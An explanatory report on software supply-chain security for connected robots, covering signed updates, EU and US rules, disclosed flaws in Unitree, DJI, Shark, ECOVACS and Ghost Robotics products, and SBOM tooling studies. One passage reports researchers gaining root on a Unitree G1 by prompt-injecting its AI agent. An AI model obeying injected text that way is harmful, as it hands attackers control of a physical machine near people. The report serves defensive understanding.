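# Software supply-chain requirements for autonomous robots: component lists, signed updates and on-board inference

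## The software inside a connected robot and who can change it

A connected robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, moves on its own and exchanges data with other computers over a network. The maker is the company that builds the robot and issues its software. It combines its own programs with open-source packages, machine-learning models and firmware (software stored in a device's chips that starts and runs its hardware). Much of the robot's software comes from other companies or from volunteers. The maker also keeps changing the software after the sale by sending new versions over the network. The suppliers and the delivery channels together make up the robot's software supply chain.

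Other connected devices have such chains too, but robots also move. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run learned models, that physical motion can amplify an error before any program corrects it. A perception model that is harmless on a server can become hazardous when its output drives motors.

The example from here on is a warehouse mobile robot, a flat, wheeled machine that drives under a rack of goods, lifts it and carries it to a packing station. It has two drive motors, a laser scanner, several cameras, a small computer and a Wi-Fi link. It does not exactly match any real product, but its parts are ordinary.

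### From the motors to the cloud

Each drive motor has a controller board with its own small processor. Its firmware reads the wheel's position and adjusts the motor's current thousands of times a second to keep the wheel at the speed the main computer last commanded. The command arrives over a CAN bus, a two-wire link that carmakers also use.

When the power comes on, the main computer first runs a bootloader, a small program that prepares the memory, finds the operating system and starts it. The operating system, usually a version of Linux, divides the processor and memory among the other programs and contains the drivers for the cameras and the CAN bus.

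ROS 2 runs on top of Linux and is the open-source middleware through which many robots' programs exchange messages. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes it as a set of libraries for message passing, hardware drivers and ready-made algorithms, with tools for simulation and debugging. A program publishes messages under a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. In the warehouse robot, the navigation program publishes a forward speed and a turning rate many times a second. A driver program subscribes to these messages, calculates each wheel's speed and sends it to the motor controllers. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages, but these security features are off by default. Without them, any program that can reach the robot's internal network may be able to publish its own speed commands.

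The maker packs many of these programs into containers. A container holds one program and the libraries it needs, isolated from other containers, so the maker can replace the navigation program without affecting the camera program. However, three containers may hold three versions of the same encryption library, and fixing one does not fix the other two.

One container runs a neural network that finds people, pallets and racks in the camera images. What the network recognises depends on its model weights, which are learned numbers stored in a separate file. Replacing that file can change what the robot treats as a person without any change to the program code.

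Two more parts of the software run outside the robot. Shift supervisors use a phone app to pause robots and look up faults. The maker's cloud service assigns jobs, stores the building map and distributes over-the-air updates, which are new software sent to the robot over a network. It also receives telemetry, the data the robot sends about its state and surroundings.

Feng and colleagues sort such parts into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud, edge and data. They present this as one possible division. It helps trace how a fault spreads, since failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. If someone deletes a wall from the map in the cloud, the navigation program plans a route through that wall, and the motor controllers follow it.

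The table shows who typically supplies each part and who can replace it once the warehouse owns the robot. Makers differ most in whether they give the owner an administrator password.

| Part | Usual supplier | Who can replace it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Motor-controller firmware | Manufacturer of the motor drive, as a finished file | The maker, through the main computer, if the drive allows it; otherwise a technician with a cable |
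| Bootloader | Chip manufacturer for the first stage; board supplier and maker for later stages | Nobody, where the first stage is permanent; the maker for the rest, though a failed write can leave the robot unable to start |
| Operating system | Linux developers and a distributor; chip manufacturer for some drivers | The maker; the owner, with an administrator's password |
| ROS 2 and its packages | Open-source projects, universities and companies | The maker; the owner, with an administrator's password |
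| Containers | The maker, building on public base images | The maker, one at a time; sometimes the firm that installed the robots |
| Model weights | The maker, often starting from a published model | The maker |
| Phone app | The maker, through an app store | The maker; the store can also withdraw it |
| Cloud service | The maker, on rented servers | The maker, at any time, without touching the robot |

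Most of the original suppliers cannot change the robot's software directly. A Linux distributor's fix, for example, normally reaches the warehouse only after the maker has built it into an update. The owner, whose staff work beside the machine, can change the least. An owner can disconnect the robot from the network or switch it off, but usually needs the maker to repair its software. Mayoral-Vilches argues that makers escape accountability for security and shift the burden to end users. He has an interest in the matter, since the robot-security company Alias Robotics partly funded the research, but the division of control in the table supports at least half of his complaint.

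### Hashes, keys and signatures

A robot that accepts software over a network needs a way to tell the maker's files from anyone else's. The usual method is a digital signature, a value made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who approved the file and whether it has changed since it was signed.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. A key pair is two linked numbers or sets of numbers, called the secret key and the public key. The maker keeps the secret key and puts the public key into every robot at the factory.

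Suppose the maker wants to send a file with speed limits of 12, 15 and 20 decimetres per second for three zones of the warehouse. A toy hash adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 47, so the hash is 14.

A miniature version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how the keys work. The maker multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the secret key is 7. The numbers 3 and 7 work together because their product, 21, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. As a result, if the maker raises a number below 33 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, anyone can recover the original number by raising that remainder to the 3rd power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33.

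- The maker signs: 14⁷ leaves a remainder of 20, so the signature is 20. The maker sends the file and the signature together.
- The robot checks: 20³ = 8,000 leaves a remainder of 14. The robot also hashes the file it received and gets 14. The two agree, and it installs the file.
- An attacker on the network changes the middle limit from 15 to 25. The robot's hash of the altered file is now 24, the signature still yields 14, and the robot rejects the file.

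The toy example is weaker than real systems in two ways. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret key, whereas real RSA keys commonly use a number with more than 600 digits. The toy hash is also easy to defeat: limits of 10, 17 and 20 also add up to 47, so an attacker could swap them in and the signature would still be valid. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody has published two different files that give the same one.

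It is less certain than it was how long today's keys will remain secure. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that around the start of December 2026 eight large US technology companies joined the National Security Agency in urging a move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency had warned that AI companies had made discoveries, not yet public, that might seriously weaken the protection of sensitive data, though it saw no immediate and widespread danger. The appeal concerned encryption, but common signature schemes rest on related mathematics. A warehouse robot may work for ten years. If the public key and the program that checks signatures are permanently fixed in its chip, no update can move that first check to a new scheme.

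### Four ways the chain fails

A component can have a known flaw. For example, a researcher might find that a malformed image crashes the library that decodes the robot's camera pictures. Once the flaw receives a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability, attackers can read about it too. The maker may have no record that the library is in the robot, or may have the record but put off patching it. A signature doesn't protect the robot, because the maker signed the flawed library along with everything else. Two remedies are a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a product's components and how they depend on each other, and a legal duty to patch.

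If someone who controls the warehouse Wi-Fi, a download server or a technician's USB stick substitutes a different update, the robot's signature check will catch it. This protection depends on keeping the secret key safe, because an attacker who steals it can produce updates that every robot of that make accepts as genuine. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets for attackers as AI moves into robots and vehicles. This is consistent with the table above, since one break-in at the maker reaches more machines than break-ins at individual warehouses do.

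A maker that is hostile, or acting under government orders, can also send a harmful update with a valid signature. If the maker goes bankrupt, the updates stop, and the signature check then works against the owner because the robot rejects software fixes from anyone without the secret key. Stronger signing therefore makes the robot safer against strangers but more dependent on one company. Much of the disagreement over how to govern robots is about how much of that dependence a buyer or a country should accept.

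In the last case, the robot uploads camera images and a floor plan because its maker designed it to. Every component is current and every file is authentic, yet the warehouse has sent pictures of its staff and stock to a server it does not control. Component lists and signatures do little to prevent this. The relevant questions are where the models run, what the telemetry contains and whether an outsider can check either.

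### Regulating the product: the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security duties for "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, wherever they were made. The term covers hardware and software whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, so it clearly includes the warehouse robot. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, and a company that markets robots under its own name counts as a manufacturer even if others build them.

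The law also covers the maker's cloud service if the maker developed it or had it developed and the robot would lose one of its functions without it. The service that assigns jobs meets that test. The rules for these remote services do not cover marketing websites, cloud services that others designed outside the maker's responsibility, or the security of the maker's corporate network as a whole.

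Open-source software follows separate rules. A group that gives away a ROS 2 package and earns no money from it is not placing a product on the market, so the maker that builds the package into a robot is responsible for the result. Foundations that provide long-term support for such software for commercial use are "open-source software stewards", which have lighter duties and cannot be fined.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) excludes motor vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules, medical devices, in vitro diagnostic devices, marine equipment, and products certified under the EU's civil aviation regulation, because these have their own safety laws. It also excludes products developed exclusively for defence or national security. The aviation exclusion depends on certification, so it does not cover a drone that flies without a certificate. The CRA also covers a hospital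 delivery cart unless the cart legally counts as a medical device.

The law entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages:

- 11 June 2026: the rules on the independent bodies that will assess higher-risk products.
- 11 September 2026: the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.
- 11 December 2027: everything else, including the security requirements for the product and the duty to handle its vulnerabilities.

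Robots placed on the market before the last of these dates are exempt from the main requirements unless they later undergo a "substantial modification", a change that affects their compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which they were assessed. An update that turned the rack carrier into a night patrol robot could well qualify. The reporting duty covers products already in use, even if they are never modified.

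No later amendment has moved these dates. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's European association, called for tying application dates to the availability of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, repeated the September 2026 and December 2027 dates, and Stanislavova gave the same ones on 7 December 2026.

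The route for incident reports may still change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would send reports under several laws through a single EU entry point, and Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* lists the CRA among those laws. In October 2026 the member states agreed to seek national entry points instead, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations were to follow once the European Parliament had settled its position. A separate omnibus on AI has already passed. Since 2 August 2026 it has linked the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement to compliance with the CRA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

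Robot makers also face an earlier deadline under a different law, the EU's new Machinery Regulation. From January 2027, it will require network-connected robots to resist tampering and digital intrusion throughout their life, software updates included, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Robotics at a global regulatory crossroads* (2025).

### Regulating by origin: the Covered List

The main US measure depends on where the robot was produced. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new equipment authorizations, which most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them. *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots* (Miller, 2026) reports that the FCC added foreign-produced humanoids, robot dogs and other advanced robotic devices to the list in July 2026. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the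 Crosshairs* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the recent additions as neutral between countries on paper but widely understood to target China.

This approach targets hostile or coerced makers, whom a product standard can hardly detect. EU law also leaves room for it. Under the CRA, member states may not impose their own cybersecurity requirements on the sale of compliant products, but according to the law's preamble, they may restrict products or suppliers based on "non-technical factors" if the restriction complies with the rest of EU law.

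## Security failures found in robots in use

Product rules and restrictions by origin both rest on assumptions about how a robot's software fails. The public record of actual failures is short and mostly recent, and consists largely of flaws that independent researchers found in robots already on sale, often by buying one and taking it apart. The worst flaws gave them root access, or full administrator control of a robot's computer.

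### Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs

On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect robots made by the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker in radio range could gain root access, and an infected robot could then find and take over others nearby without human help. All the units used the same built-in key, so anyone who knew it could pose as the owner. The robots also passed text from the Wi-Fi settings to their operating system in a way that let part of the text run as a command, an error known as command injection.

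One flaw affected four Unitree products because they share code. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, all Unitree models use firmware from a single codebase. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release a software update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

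An attacker using Bluetooth has to be in the same building or street. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described an attack that works from anywhere in a 2025 talk for the CCC, a German hackers' association. They used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service to take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also gained root access through the robot's AI agent by prompt injection, which means feeding a language model text that it treats as instructions.

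*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 that Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, found in seven days of work on a robot they had bought together. One let a sender run programs as root without logging in, through DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 usually runs on. This is a practical example of the risk of using ROS 2 with its security features off. In the other, the robot accepted data that had been altered in the owner's Android app.

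In the same month, a US government catalogue published a weakness in Unitree's firmware updates. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), Unitree encrypted the updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update that a robot would still trust. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. Encryption of this sort is no substitute for a signature, though an attacker would still have to get the altered file onto a robot.

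Laflamme published two more flaws on 27 August 2026, both in the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. An attacker could exploit one from the local network and the other from within Bluetooth range, and each gave root access to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes the local-network flaw to a combination of three weaknesses, including an entry point that required no login and a key that any program on the robot could read.

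The Bluetooth flaw depended on errors in both the robot and Unitree's cloud service. The robot accepted the first setup messages from anyone nearby, without pairing. Later steps required a secret key specific to that robot, but the cloud service gave such keys to any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attacker with no credentials, which was nearly accurate only while the cloud service was giving out the keys.

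Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure. This stopped the demonstrated attack for every G1 EDU at once, but the faulty code remained on the robots, and someone who already held a robot's key could still reach it. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed firmware version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked. He praised the company's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards for his findings. He had called the attack wormable, like the one from 2025, but tested its spread only between two robots in one room. The disclosure listed the affected firmware, up to version 1.5.2, but not the number of exposed G1 EDU robots.

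OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a further command-injection flaw in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 of Unitree's Go2. The flaw was published on 24 October 2026 and scores 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

### Vacuum cleaners and the clouds behind them

The security failures affecting the most robots have been in household models. In early 2026, an owner named Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a video game controller. The app connected to DJI's cloud with the access token for his own machine, but the cloud accepted that token for other people's vacuums too. According to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, he could receive data from roughly 7,000 devices in more than 20 countries, including live video, microphone audio and detailed floor plans. He showed a journalist that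 the journalist's own vacuum was cleaning the living room.

AI CERTs, a certification business and a less authoritative source, gives a slightly lower count of about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. It reports that DJI made server-side repairs on 8 and 10 February 2026 and later paid $30,000. This flaw is probably the household-robot flaw that US officials cited in the determination behind the July 2026 Covered List entry. It exposed homes to a stranger, and DJI repaired it after learning of it, so the case is evidence of weak security rather than hostile intent.

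The American brand Shark had made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. Each connected Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the maker's cloud service at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that the certificates' permissions also covered other vacuums, so he could use a certificate taken from one machine to send commands to another. On models with the hardware, he could also access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Shark's cloud correctly established which device was connecting (authentication) but did a poor job of controlling what that device could do (authorisation).

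The researcher reported the problem to the maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. He published his findings in July, before SharkNinja fixed the problem on 20 July. The company made the fix entirely in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install, and no update had been available to them before then.

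Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one AWS region, and about 674,000 of them gave a reply associated with the command feature. Rogerson writes that the devices responded to a "command probe", while Modern Robotics & A.I. describes them as visible on the network. tokay0 took control only of a vacuum he had bought himself, so the figure doesn't show that anyone broke into 674,000 homes, or that every one of those machines would have obeyed a command. It also doesn't show how many had cameras.

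The count could also be too low. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that AWS regions are clusters of data centres isolated from one another. A one-day count in one region therefore misses vacuums served by other regions and any that were offline. The most defensible reading is that a single permission error left several hundred thousand vacuums open to attack, with no public evidence that criminals exploited it.

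CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists seven model lines that used a built-in key and downloaded code without checking its integrity. An attacker could have sent them malicious updates. The remedy was new firmware, with a different minimum version for several of the lines.

### A robot dog for armed forces

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Its weaknesses are nonetheless basic. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) announced three high-severity flaws that Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio had discovered in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app.

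The most serious flaw scores 8.7 on the CVSS scale. It let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the machine and trigger the emergency stop. The second flaw let a modified app join the real operator's session unnoticed. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. All three require a connection to the robot's own network, so an attacker would need to be near the robot on patrol rather than elsewhere on the internet. INCIBE knew of no cloud or firmware fix and did not say how many robots were affected.

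INCIBE had already published an advisory on this robot, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which covered one critical and two high-severity flaws in version 0.27.2. Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio contributed to it with three researchers from the company Ethonshield.

### What a count of vulnerabilities can tell

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first results, which use data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 describe weaknesses that require someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 probably describe flaws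 that an attacker can use only after getting onto the machine some other way.

The larger total is not a count of robot flaws, since only 255 of the records are specific to robots. Within that group:

- 167 records (65.5%) allowed an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software.
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement. It stresses that these are not proven attacks.

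The figure for fixes is the most troubling of these and the easiest to misread. Confirmed evidence of a repair is missing for 128 records, but some of those flaws may have been fixed. As with the G1 EDU, a maker can release firmware that fixes a flaw without anyone outside the company checking it. Repairs in the cloud are even harder to confirm because they leave no new version number on the robot. Developers of open-source AI software usually make their changes in public, so part of the gap between 50% and 90% may reflect how visible repairs are. An owner who cannot find out whether a flaw has been fixed still has to plan as if it hasn't.

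Any such total also depends on which robots researchers examine. Laflamme and Ruikai could pool their money for a Go2, but few people can buy an industrial robot arm to take apart at home. A maker with many entries may have worse security, cheaper products or a better reward programme, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The total depends on reporting habits too. In a 2019 forum thread, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, one participant blamed the shortage of robot entries in the US catalogue on people not submitting any. His own team had filed three for ROS packages that year.

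As security flaws become easier to find, the number reported will rise even if robots become no less secure. The security firm IOActive (2026) argues that AI has removed the need for specialist knowledge, which once protected robots. Its evidence is a March 2026 study with Alias Robotics in which an AI agent received only a robot's product name and access to the machine. Both companies work in security and gain from alarm about it, as does VicOne, which helped to build the new database. VicOne's researchers also organise its Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions.

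Finally, records differ in how much danger they represent. One record covers the 2025 Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, while three cover a single version of the Vision 60's app. The Shark error exposed more machines than most of the other cases here could, but in a table of records it would count no more than a bug in a laboratory prototype.

### Sorting the cases

The table brings together the ten cases above, with the two Vision 60 advisories as one case that the 2026 flaws represent.

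| Case | Known extent | Where the repair belongs | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Bluetooth setup, 2025 | Four models | Firmware | Login |
| Unitree cloud management, 2025 | Any G1 on the internet | Cloud | Permission |
| Unitree Go2, February 2026 | Go2 robots on older firmware | Firmware | Login |
| Unitree update files, February 2026 | Apparently all models then on sale | Firmware and the maker's update process | Forged update possible |
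| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Firmware up to 1.5.2 | Cloud and firmware | Login and permission |
| Unitree Go2, October 2026 | Firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | Firmware | Command injection |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | About 6,700 to 7,000 vacuums | Cloud | Permission |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | About 674,000 replies in one region | Cloud | Permission |
| ECOVACS vacuums | Seven model lines | Firmware | Forged update possible |
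| Vision 60, 2026 | App version 5.5.0 | No repair reported | Login |

Seven of the ten failures resulted from a missing login or an overly broad permission. Two could have allowed a forged update, though there are no reports of an attacker sending one. The tenth, the October flaw in the Go2, is a different kind of coding error. Some of these classifications are debatable. The 2025 Bluetooth flaw combined a shared key with command injection, and the Unitree cloud management flaw is classified by its result, which was control over other people's robots.

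The two forged-update cases are examples of a substituted update, one of the four ways a robot's supply chain can fail. None of the ten cases involves a maker that turned hostile or went bankrupt, or data leaving by design, although other researchers have measured a steady flow of telemetry from the G1. The seven login and permission errors and the October flaw most closely resemble another of the four, a known flaw awaiting a patch, because the owner depends on the maker for the repair. But these errors were in the maker's own programs and cloud settings, so a component list would not have revealed them, and a valid signature on the software would not have prevented them.

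No case clearly involved a vulnerable third-party component. The closest is the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, because Unitree's firmware descends from the code of MIT's four-legged Cheetah robot. But INCIBE's entry locates the flaw in a script that restarts the Wi-Fi service and does not trace that script to MIT. Such components could still be common in robots, because ten publicised cases are a poor sample. A researcher who finds an outdated library has little to announce when someone else has already described the flaw and given it a CVE.

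## Software bills of materials: how they are made, used and required

A maker can replace an outdated library only if it knows that the library is in the robot, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) provides that information. SBOMs appeal to regulators partly because the maker only has to list what it ships, without changing the product. Compiling that list looks easy but is difficult, and more so for a robot than for a website.

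### Scanning the source, the build or the finished file

The build is the step that turns source code into files a computer can run. A tool can make the component list before, during or after the build, and the results differ. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner agencies, therefore includes a field for the stage at which the list was made.

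In a source scan, the tool reads the files in which developers declare the packages they use, before the software is built. A project file names the packages they asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file, which a package manager writes when it works out what to install, gives the exact version of each package and of its transitive dependencies, meaning everything that the package needs in turn. A source scan is quick, but it describes what the developers intended to build and may include testing tools that never reach a robot.

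A tool can record each file that goes into a program during the build. This should give the most accurate component list, but only a company that can run the build can make one. A robot maker cannot make one for a motor drive whose firmware arrives as a finished file.

After the build, a tool can produce a component list by examining the finished file or container. In a container, it reads the database of installed Linux packages, then searches the other files for version numbers and recognisable stretches of code. Owners, laboratories and regulators who lack the source code have no other method. It works poorly when the build has stripped names and version numbers from the program.

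### Fields, identifiers and formats

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set seven minimum fields: supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the list, and time of writing. CISA's revision has 17. The additions include each component's licence and hash, the author's digital signature, and the name of the tool used to generate the list. The revision also renames "supplier" to "producer" because it was unclear whether "supplier" included distributors. An author who leaves a field empty should now state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

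Names alone are poor identifiers because unrelated projects often share a name. A package URL, or purl, combines the package's ecosystem (such as Ubuntu or Python), name and version, so anyone who knows where a package came from can work out its purl. A Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) identifier gives the vendor, product and version, and the US National Vulnerability Database uses CPEs to mark the products each vulnerability affects. CPEs suit commercial software that no package manager handles, but people must agree on how to write the vendor's name.

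The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that is compatible with others. The choice of format matters less than the content. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found that two popular tools gave results that differed only in syntax between the two formats.

Here is a shortened CycloneDX list for the warehouse robot, with invented package names. Viewpipe prepares the camera pictures and relies on libframe to convert them between image formats. Label-reader reads the codes on the racks.

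```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
    "component": { "type": "device", "bom-ref": "robot",
                   "name": "rack-carrier", "version": "7.3.0" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "container", "bom-ref": "camera",
      "name": "camera-program", "version": "7.3.0" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "viewpipe",
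      "name": "viewpipe", "version": "1.9.0",
      "purl": "pkg:deb/ubuntu/viewpipe@1.9.0?arch=arm64" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "libframe",
      "name": "libframe", "version": "2.4.1",
      "purl": "pkg:deb/ubuntu/libframe@2.4.1?arch=arm64",
      "cpe": "cpe:2.3:a:frameproject:libframe:2.4.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*" },
    { "type": "application", "bom-ref": "label-reader",
      "name": "label-reader", "version": "3.1" }
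  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "robot", "dependsOn": ["camera", "label-reader"] },
    { "ref": "camera", "dependsOn": ["viewpipe"] },
    { "ref": "viewpipe", "dependsOn": ["libframe"] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "unknown", "assemblies": ["label-reader"] }
  ]
}
```

The `dependencies` part links the robot to the camera program, the camera program to viewpipe, and viewpipe to libframe. The last entry marks the contents of label-reader as unknown because its supplier delivers only a finished file. A full list for such a robot could easily include hundreds of components. If three containers each hold a copy of the same library, and the details of the copies differ, CISA's guidance calls for three entries.

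### One flaw, from CVE to VEX statement

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture can make libframe run an attacker's commands, in every version before 2.4.3. The flaw receives a CVE, and the following happens:

1. The maker's scanner compares the identifiers in the SBOM with a vulnerability database. It finds libframe 2.4.1, and the dependencies lead from there to the camera program.
2. An engineer checks whether an attacker could reach the fault. It lies in a function that decodes one compressed image format. The robot's cameras do not produce that format, and the camera program never calls the function.
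3. The maker issues a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice on whether the vulnerability affects its product. It gives the status "not affected" and the reason, which is that the robot never runs the vulnerable code. The other statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation".
4. The warehouse's scanner reads the VEX statement and drops its alarm.

However, label-reader contains its own copy of libframe 2.4.1. Its supplier linked the library statically, which copied the library's code into the program file, so there is no separate libframe file for a scanner to find. Label-reader also decodes the dangerous format, since supervisors can send it photographs of damaged labels from the phone app. The robot is therefore vulnerable, although the maker issued its VEX statement in good faith. Updating the libframe package would not fix the copy inside label-reader.

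CISA wants SBOM recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect them if that component is not listed. That conclusion is safe only when the list is complete. In this case, the "unknown" entry for label-reader is the warehouse's only warning that the list may be incomplete, and a scanner that looks for names and versions may well ignore it. The maker could ask the supplier for an SBOM of label-reader and link to it, which CISA's guidance allows. Anyone who doubts a list can also use binary analysis to look for missing components.

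Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for passing on a judgement. It does not check the judgement, which the producer has to make. Because the producer would also have to pay for a patch, a "not affected" statement with no reason given is worth little.

### How far the tools disagree

In the largest recent comparison, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, September 2026) ran three widely used generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. For each project they made a fresh lock file and measured what share of its packages each tool reported. They then removed the lock files and ran the tools again. The table gives the average shares.

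| Tool | JavaScript, with lock files | Rust, with lock files | Rust, project file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | Empty list |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | 3.2% |

The low JavaScript scores overstate the tools' errors, because Syft and Trivy leave out many development dependencies, which programmers need for building and testing but which normally do not run in the product. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving them out is defensible in a list of what a robot runs, but Syft did so only for projects that use npm, the most common JavaScript package manager, and listed everything for projects that use Yarn or pnpm. The contents of a maker's SBOM can therefore depend on which package manager its programmers use. Trivy tries to leave out development packages but includes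 some by mistake.

Prado and colleagues trace most of the differences to the standards, which define how to describe a component but not which components to list. Other differences come from quirks of the tools. Cdxgen skips any folder named "examples". Where a project uses a package under an alias, Syft recorded the real name while cdxgen and Trivy recorded the alias, so a search for one name would miss entries under the other. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any component, although the field has been a minimum element since 2021.

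Zhou and colleagues got much better results on 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Given lock files, Syft and Trivy produced identical lists that matched the lock files exactly in names and versions. This conflicts with the table's 83.85% for Trivy on Rust, possibly because the two teams used different versions of Trivy and different projects. Both teams used the lock file as the input and as the reference for checking the output, so they tested whether a tool can copy a lock file correctly, not whether the lock file matches what a company ships.

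Many projects have no lock file to copy. In Zhou and colleagues' sample of 243 Python projects, only 23 came with one, and attempts to create one automatically succeeded for 42 of the other 220.

Researchers have no agreed set of correct results for judging SBOM tools, a problem examined in *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026). Studies that built their own set found weaker performance. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's tool listed more Python and Java components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's list was more accurate in both languages. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found only moderate accuracy in detecting Python packages and poor accuracy for suppliers and licences.

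These errors carry over into the search for vulnerabilities. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine scanners examined the same application and reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. A maker that relied on the lowest count could have missed many vulnerable dependencies, but a high count may be mostly false alarms. Zhou and colleagues gave accurate lists to two scanners and then inspected the source code of 16 projects by hand. Of the 113 vulnerabilities the scanners reported, only 9 were real. In most of the false alarms, the project contained the faulty package but never called the faulty code.

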